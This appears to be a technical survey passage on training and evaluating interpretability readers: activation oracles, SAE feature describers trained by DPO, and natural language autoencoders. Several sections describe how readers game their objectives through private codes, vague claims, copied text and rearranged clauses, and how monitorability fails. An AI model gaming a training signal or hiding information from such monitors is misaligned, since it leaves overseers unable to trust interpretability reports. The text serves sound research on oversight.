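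Some of the successes may be accidental. Bridge entities are often famous, and an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics tends to name famous works and people even when it receives a zero vector. Pepper and colleagues could have estimated the accidental rate from their existing descriptions by searching each prompt's descriptions for another prompt's bridge entity, but they do not report doing this. Their plots of success by position can't be used for the estimate because the prompts are aligned at the first position where either reader named the entity, which leaves almost no successes before that point.

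Even a reliable mention of Plato has two possible explanations. The model may have represented Plato as an intermediate step towards "Athens", as Pepper and colleagues suggest. Or the activation may have represented only *The Republic*, and the frozen model added its author while writing the description. The second explanation is plausible because the experiment used only prompts for which the model could name the author when asked.

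A text-only control would help detect guessing. If the model often mentions Plato when asked in text what "The Republic" means, finding Plato in a description is weak evidence of a hidden reasoning step. A stronger test would be to train a copy of the model to attribute the book to someone else, then read the copy's activations with the original model. If the new author appeared in the descriptions, the name could only have come from the activations.

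### Whether an oracle's confidence tracks its correctness

If an oracle's confidence were reliable, a researcher could use it to identify and ignore guesses. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested whether it is reliable on the secret-word task. They used four oracles, from 8 to 27 billion parameters, with 20 possible words and 6,000 trials for each oracle and method. All four oracles were right more often than one time in 20, which is the most they could achieve without activations, because their input would then be identical for every word.

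The table compares five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an oracle that is 80 per cent confident and right 80 per cent of the time has an error of zero. AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, Qwen3-8B | AUC, range over four oracles |
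|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 41% | 0.58 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 41% | 0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 41% | 0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 40% | 0.06 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Relative probability of each of the 20 words | 65% | 0.08 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22 per cent of its answers were right, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. But when the researchers asked the same question and compared the probabilities of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", the probabilities were somewhat informative for every oracle. The oracles' activations thus contained some information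 about their own reliability that the written scores didn't show.

Comparing the 20 candidate words directly worked best and also made the answers more accurate. When the oracle answered in free text, most of its wrong answers weren't among the candidates. It wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question. In a third to a half of these failures, the right word still had the highest probability of the 20, so a wrong written answer doesn't mean the oracle extracted nothing from the activation.

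A researcher looking for an unknown secret won't have a list of candidates, though, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the question 20 times and using agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* uses a similar method as a filter. On its version of the secret-word task, 46.6 per cent of single answers were right. Keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases passed the filter. About 18 per cent of all cases were both right and kept, so the filter discarded well over half of the right answers.

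Agreement among samples works as a measure of confidence when wrong answers vary from one sample to the next, but it fails when the model reading the activation has a default answer. An oracle that answers 10 to every arithmetic problem could give the same answer in every sample, and an adapter at a low injection scale may repeat the description that its bias makes most likely. A useful check is to repeat the question without the activation. If the same answer comes back, agreement among the samples is no evidence that the answer came from the activation.

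## Training on behavioural scores or reconstruction instead

The controls in the previous section can expose an ungrounded description, but they don't train a reader to write a better one. Researchers can do that by using a test as the training signal. Pepper and colleagues propose this for generation scoring, which counts how many texts written from a description activate the feature, but they did not try it. They call the idea "RL from internal rewards", where RL (reinforcement learning) means training a model on scores for its own output. Other groups have trained readers on feature activity, or on how well a second model can rebuild an activation from its description.

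### From a score to a gradient

Backpropagation can't pass through a score on finished text, but it can pass through the probability of that text. Suppose a reader writes description z for vector h with probability q(z | h), and the description's score is r(z). The gradient of the expected score is

∇ Σ q(z | h) r(z) = Σ q(z | h) r(z) ∇ ln q(z | h),

where both sums run over all possible descriptions. The right-hand side is an average over what the reader writes, so a few samples are enough for a rough estimate. Following ∇ ln q(z | h) is what a cross-entropy step does, except that z is now the reader's own description instead of a reference label. A policy-gradient step, as this is called, therefore resembles cross-entropy training on the reader's own output, with each description weighted by its score.

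Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) sets those weights by comparing several descriptions of the same vector. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a reader had written these four descriptions of feature 41101, the one for event-handling code:

| Description | Hit rate | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|
| a small hill or mound of earth | 0% | −0.73 |
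| a formal meeting or announcement | 3% | −0.66 |
| a device that detects and reports an event | 17% | −0.32 |
| event listener and callback functions in code | 100% | +1.71 |

The update makes the last description more likely and the other three less likely. If all four had a hit rate of zero, every weight would be zero and the reader would learn nothing from this feature.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of descriptions instead. If y₊ has a better score than y₋, the loss is

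L = −ln σ( β ln [q(y₊ | h) / q₀(y₊ | h)] − β ln [q(y₋ | h) / q₀(y₋ | h)] ).

σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and q₀ is a frozen copy of the reader, saved before this stage. At the start q equals q₀, so the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, for every pair. It falls as y₊ becomes more probable relative to y₋ than it was under q₀. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the reader close to q₀. The loss depends on which of y₊ and y₋ scored higher, but not on the size of the difference.

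With DPO, researchers can generate and score all the descriptions before training. Each update then needs only forward and backward passes over known texts, as in cross-entropy training. GRPO requires generating new descriptions with the reader and scoring them throughout training.

Training one of Pepper and colleagues' adapters on behavioural scores would take 20,480 test conversations per update, assuming a batch of 256 vectors, eight descriptions per vector and ten conversations per description. Their longest runs on the Goodfire features lasted 800 updates, which would require about 16 million conversations. At the speed they measured for the 8B model, generating 50 tokens per conversation would take roughly 160 GPU-hours in total, compared with 4 to 6 for cross-entropy training. Using fewer descriptions per vector would reduce this time but make the gradient noisier, while using fewer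 updates would reduce it but give the adapter less training.

### Ranking descriptions by feature activity

*SAEExplainer* uses DPO with feature activity as the score. It fine-tunes chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B to describe SAE features of the same models. It inserts each feature's direction in the same way as Activation Oracles.

The reader is first trained with cross-entropy on 10,000 to 40,000 labels from Neuronpedia. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each of 5,000 to 10,000 new features. A language model writes four texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activity anywhere in those texts.

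The best candidate becomes the preferred description if its score passes a minimum set for that layer and the worst candidate's score is at least 10 per cent lower. The rejected description is the highest-scoring candidate that is at least 15 per cent below the best. For example, if the six scores were 50, 44, 41, 12, 0 and 0, the pair would be the candidates that scored 50 and 41.

*SAEExplainer* describes its rejected examples as plausible explanations that fail to activate the feature. But under this rule, a rejected description can activate the feature strongly, as the one scoring 41 does. Pairs with close scores can teach finer distinctions, but they are noisy. Each score is a maximum over only four texts, so the scores of two equally good descriptions could easily differ by 15 per cent by chance.

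After one round of DPO, the improved reader writes new candidates, usually for the same features, and a second round trains it on those. One Llama feature shows the intended effect. After the supervised stage, its description was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it passed the test. The first round of DPO changed the subject to shipbuilding and naval history, and 80 per cent of the new texts passed. The second added the commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and all the texts passed.

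The table gives average results for 300 held-out features from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4 mini did the scoring. Generative accuracy is the share of ten texts in which the feature's activity exceeds half its recorded maximum, a much stricter threshold than the zero used by Pepper and colleagues. The input and output scores come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests of what activates a feature and how it affects the model's output.

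| | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia labels used in the supervised stage | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| Reader after both rounds of DPO | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Gain from the first round over the supervised stage | 26 points | 20.3 points | 5 points |

The second round raised all three scores a little, so subtracting the first round's gain from the final score gives an upper limit for the supervised stage of about 32 per cent on generative accuracy and 48 per cent on input score. Both are slightly below the labels' own scores. On this SAE, the reader beat the labels on these two tests only after training on feature activity.

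Generative accuracy is close to the training reward, since both depend on texts written from the description. Their prompts differ, which reduces the risk that the reader has learned to exploit one prompt, but a large gain is still to be expected. The output score is more independent, and its gain is much smaller. The final reader leads the labels by 6.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 12.7). The human test described earlier, in which annotators used the descriptions to choose between similar texts, is better evidence that the descriptions improved.

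Training on activity also reduced the number of interchangeable descriptions. *SAEExplainer* took the 10 per cent of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share of them were also among the 10 per cent with the most similar descriptions. If the two kinds of similarity were unrelated, that share would be 10 per cent. It was 15.9 per cent for the Neuronpedia labels and 3.7 per cent for the trained reader. A generic label rarely leads to texts that activate a particular feature strongly, so this reward discourages the repetition that cross-entropy training copies from the reference labels.

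The opposite risk is a description that is too narrow. When the researchers increased the number of candidates per feature from two to six and then ten, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell at each step. Picking the best from a larger set of candidates favours descriptions that name an especially strong trigger, even if they leave out other things the feature does.

Another example from the paper may show this. The reader described a Llama feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A text written from this description named three such films in one sentence and produced an activity of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0 on Neuronpedia. *SAEExplainer* presents this as a success, and the description is certainly better than GPT-5's label, "third-person singular present-tense verbs", which scored zero. But the score would be just as high if the feature also responded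 to things the description omits.

On one A100, the supervised stage takes about an hour for the 8B and 9B models, as does each round of DPO. Writing and scoring the candidates takes another three to four hours per round. With two rounds, the total is 9 to 11 hours, compared with about one hour for cross-entropy alone.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

An ordinary activation taken from the middle of a text has no SAE encoder of its own, so feature activity can't serve as a reward for describing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring a description on whether the activation can be rebuilt from it.

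Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser is the reader. It receives the activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this description. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from, with a trained linear map and offset that turn its own final activation into a guess at the original. If the verbaliser writes z and the reconstructor returns ĥ(z), the loss is

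L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where h is the activation scaled to length one. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus this loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 thus means that 30 per cent of the squared error remains.

Reconstruction is a third criterion, separate from label agreement and behavioural scoring. Its loss compares the original activation h with the vector reconstructed from the description. It uses no reference description and doesn't test whether the generated description predicts how the model or any of its features will behave. A low loss means the text carries a lot of information about h that this reconstructor can use, whether or not the text is true when a person reads it as English.

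The reconstructor is trained by regression to predict the original activations from the verbaliser's descriptions. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO in the versions for open models), which rewards it more when the reconstruction error is smaller.

Reinforcement learning did not work well when it started from plain copies. The verbaliser had never processed a mid-layer activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. In some early runs the FVE rose while the text degenerated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut passages off at random points and prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Claude receives the passage but not the activation, so its answers are guesses. The verbaliser learns by cross-entropy to write the guess that goes with each activation, and the reconstructor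 learns to predict the activation from the guess. The warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raises to 0.6 to 0.8.

A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β KL(q ‖ q₀),

where q₀ is the verbaliser after the warm start. For a fixed reconstructor, the best possible verbaliser has a simple form:

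q(z | h) is proportional to q₀(z | h) × exp(r(z)/β).

Descriptions with equal rewards therefore keep the relative probabilities they had after the warm start. If a true description and a false one allow equally good reconstruction, this training doesn't make the true one more likely relative to the false one, so any advantage the true one has comes from Claude's guesses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require readable or truthful text, and they tested whether the descriptions became useful anyway. In five settings where they expected the activation to contain certain information, such as a user's occupation, the descriptions conveyed it better as training went on, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy on a classification task rose from 83 to 86 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

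The descriptions also helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language.

In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with an autoencoder could do this without access to the model's training data, something earlier tools had not reliably let them do. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of what it wrote could have come from its own weights rather than from the activations.

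This training takes far more compute than fitting an adapter. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### Whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions

A later experiment with Anthropic's published code tested how much the warm start matters by training two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. They differed only in the text Claude wrote for the warm start, which was its best guesses for one and deliberately false statements for the other. A separate Claude model then judged the verbalisers' claims on 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

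| | Started on best guesses | Started on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser's cross-entropy after the warm start | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started on false statements ended with almost the same reconstruction accuracy as the normally trained one, but 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made it only slightly more truthful, and made the normally trained autoencoder considerably less truthful. The verbaliser learned to predict false statements nearly as well as sensible ones, so its cross-entropy loss was almost no use for detecting that the references were wrong.

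False statements can still be useful for a warm start because they vary with the text. Claude usually quoted the last word correctly even when it invented everything else, and that word appears to carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.67 when its warm start used only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token.

Reconstruction training removes some faults that cross-entropy would preserve. In another run, every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser learned to add the sentence, then stopped within the first 100 updates of reinforcement learning. A sentence that never changes conveys nothing about the activation and takes up limited space. Cross-entropy, by contrast, preserved the capital letters in Pepper and colleagues' experiment.

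These experiments used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, and most claims were implausible even with the normal warm start. Claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 are true more often. About 64 per cent of its claims about general themes were right, compared with 24 per cent of its claims about specific details. Yet its reconstructions were less accurate, with an FVE of 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to which autoencoder's claims are true more often.

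### Claims that reconstruction ignores, and false ones it uses

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* takes descriptions from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, changes one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Of the 1,517 claims tested, only about 2 per cent made a clear difference when changed. The descriptions as a whole reconstructed well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

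The figure of 2 per cent is a lower limit, because the method isn't very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when the researcher masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general subject of the description.

The paper also looked for false wording that reconstruction depends on. This required known facts, so the experiments used small models trained on stories and marketplace listings built from templates. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what the paper calls private codes. A verbaliser might write the wrong item, but consistently enough that the reconstructor could infer something about the activation from it, much as two people could agree that "Tuesday" means "yes".

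Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposed these codes. The share of affected claims that mattered to reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims continued to matter. A researcher can run this check on any autoencoder by training a second reconstructor without the first verbaliser's output.

Large autoencoders show much less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and each change lowered the FVE only slightly. These changes should have disrupted a code based on particular words. The descriptions from large models seem to score well mainly because they convey the gist, though their details are often wrong.

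Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates identifying an activation from describing it correctly. The test feeds two descriptions to a published autoencoder's reconstructor and checks which produces a vector closer to the real activation. When the alternative came from a different conversation, the activation's own description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original did so in only 60.2 per cent of comparisons. The 95 per cent confidence interval, based on 35 conversations, runs from 47 to 73 per cent, which includes chance.

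The angles between the vectors help explain this. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a change in meaning.

The 60.2 per cent figure rests on the assumption that the original description is true. Autoencoders often get details wrong, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect a reconstructor to favour either one. The small angles don't depend on this assumption, and they show that the reward for getting such a detail right is tiny, whichever version is true.

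Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the argument conceptually in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the second claim could be missing or false without affecting the reconstruction score, even though it is the one a safety researcher would care about.

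When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, so the score does favour truth to some extent. The trend was noisy, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld interpret this as evidence that the score measures closeness to the activation, and that true claims do better only because they are usually closer. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

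Experiments that change the model's behaviour provide a stronger reply. In one, Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of its activation to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the activation. The model then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time.

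In a second case, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. These results are good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model uses. But that evidence comes from the intervention, a behavioural test, and a high FVE alone would not have provided it.

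### Attempts to reward truth directly

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports an attempt to add truth to the reward by using GRPO to reward descriptions whose clauses mattered to reconstruction. The reward rose, but a separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbaliser had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what counted as a clause when the reward was calculated.

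The paper's preferred solution, RECAP, changes the model under study instead. During that model's own training, small linear classifiers learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to keep those facts readable. In the template experiments, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On the pretrained model Pythia-160M, the share of stated context words that were true rose from 6 to 44 per cent. RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance. It also can't help when researchers want to leave a finished model unchanged, and leaving the model unchanged was a main reason for using adapters.

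Denamganaï suggests adding a loss term that compares each true description with close false ones. This would directly reward the adapter for distinguishing them, whereas the difference barely affects the reconstruction score. But it would require descriptions known to be true, which are hard to obtain for claims about what a model is planning.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tried a simpler approach on Qwen3-8B. During reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the preceding text and four continuations written by Qwen3-8B, then scored its accuracy from 1 to 9. The researchers added this score to the reconstruction reward.

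Rewarding accuracy throughout training made false claims rarer, mainly because the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary verbaliser named the wrong universities, while the one trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement" and used "likely" and "or" several times. The judge was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit, but this was evidently not enough to prevent them.

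Adding the accuracy score only for the final 50 updates, after 500 without it, worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The main drawback was that the descriptions became less likely to mention a concept the researchers had added to the activations. The judge also gave no credit for claims about the model's internal state, because it couldn't check them. Longer training on this reward could therefore lead the verbaliser to describe the text more and the model less.

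Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. Together with the late accuracy reward, this raised scores on most of their tests. Another variant, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions, showed the risk of text inversion. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only those last 12 tokens, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, so a verbaliser can easily get much of the reward by copying.

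Their most encouraging result concerns information that Qwen3-8B encodes but doesn't readily output. They asked it to infer a writer's age group, native language or historical period from either the text or descriptions of its activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Reconstruction training can therefore bring out useful information, even though many individual claims in the descriptions are false.

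Every test score improved during the first 100 training updates. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions revealed less about a text's historical period and the methods Qwen used to answer maths problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps reconstruction more.

### How each objective can be gamed

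A reader can do well on any of these objectives without describing the vector correctly, but the likely failures differ.

| Training signal | How a reader can score well with a poor description |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on reference labels | reproduce the labels' style, common phrases and shared errors |
| Activity of the feature | name one strong trigger and omit the rest |
| Reconstruction of the activation | convey the gist with false details, copy the text, or use a private code |
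| A judge's rating of accuracy | make vague claims, or only claims about the text |

The best test of a reader is usually one it was not trained on. A hit rate is more informative about an adapter trained on labels than about a reader trained on feature activity. Detection scoring would be a better test of a reader trained on feature activity, because it penalises descriptions that cover only the strongest trigger. For an autoencoder, a researcher could check specific claims against a probe or an intervention on the model.

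Of the first three training signals, cross-entropy has the weakest connection to the vector, yet both *SAEExplainer* and the autoencoders begin with it. One reason is that reinforcement learning can improve only on descriptions the reader already produces sometimes. If 1 per cent of a reader's descriptions activate a feature, a group of eight has only an 8 per cent chance of containing at least one success, so most groups provide no useful comparison. If 30 per cent do, the chance is 94 per cent. Reference labels give the reader examples of good descriptions even when it has never produced one.

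The quality of this first stage continues to matter. *SAEExplainer* divided 15,000 features between its stages in two ways, and got better results with 10,000 for labels and the same 5,000 for both rounds of DPO than with 5,000 for labels and a new 5,000 for each round. In the autoencoders, the warm start also provides the readable English that the KL penalty then preserves.

The first stage of training, the warm start, is sometimes nearly sufficient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalisers from different points in training to answer questions about activations. The one that had completed only the warm start sometimes did better than those that had also undergone reinforcement learning. Pretraining the reader to reproduce the text before an activation, which needs less compute, was often competitive with both.

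For a scalar affine adapter, a behavioural reward might mostly increase α relative to b, because the hit rate seems to peak at a higher injection scale than the one used in training. A researcher can get much of that benefit without reinforcement learning by training with cross-entropy and then choosing the scale with a behavioural test.
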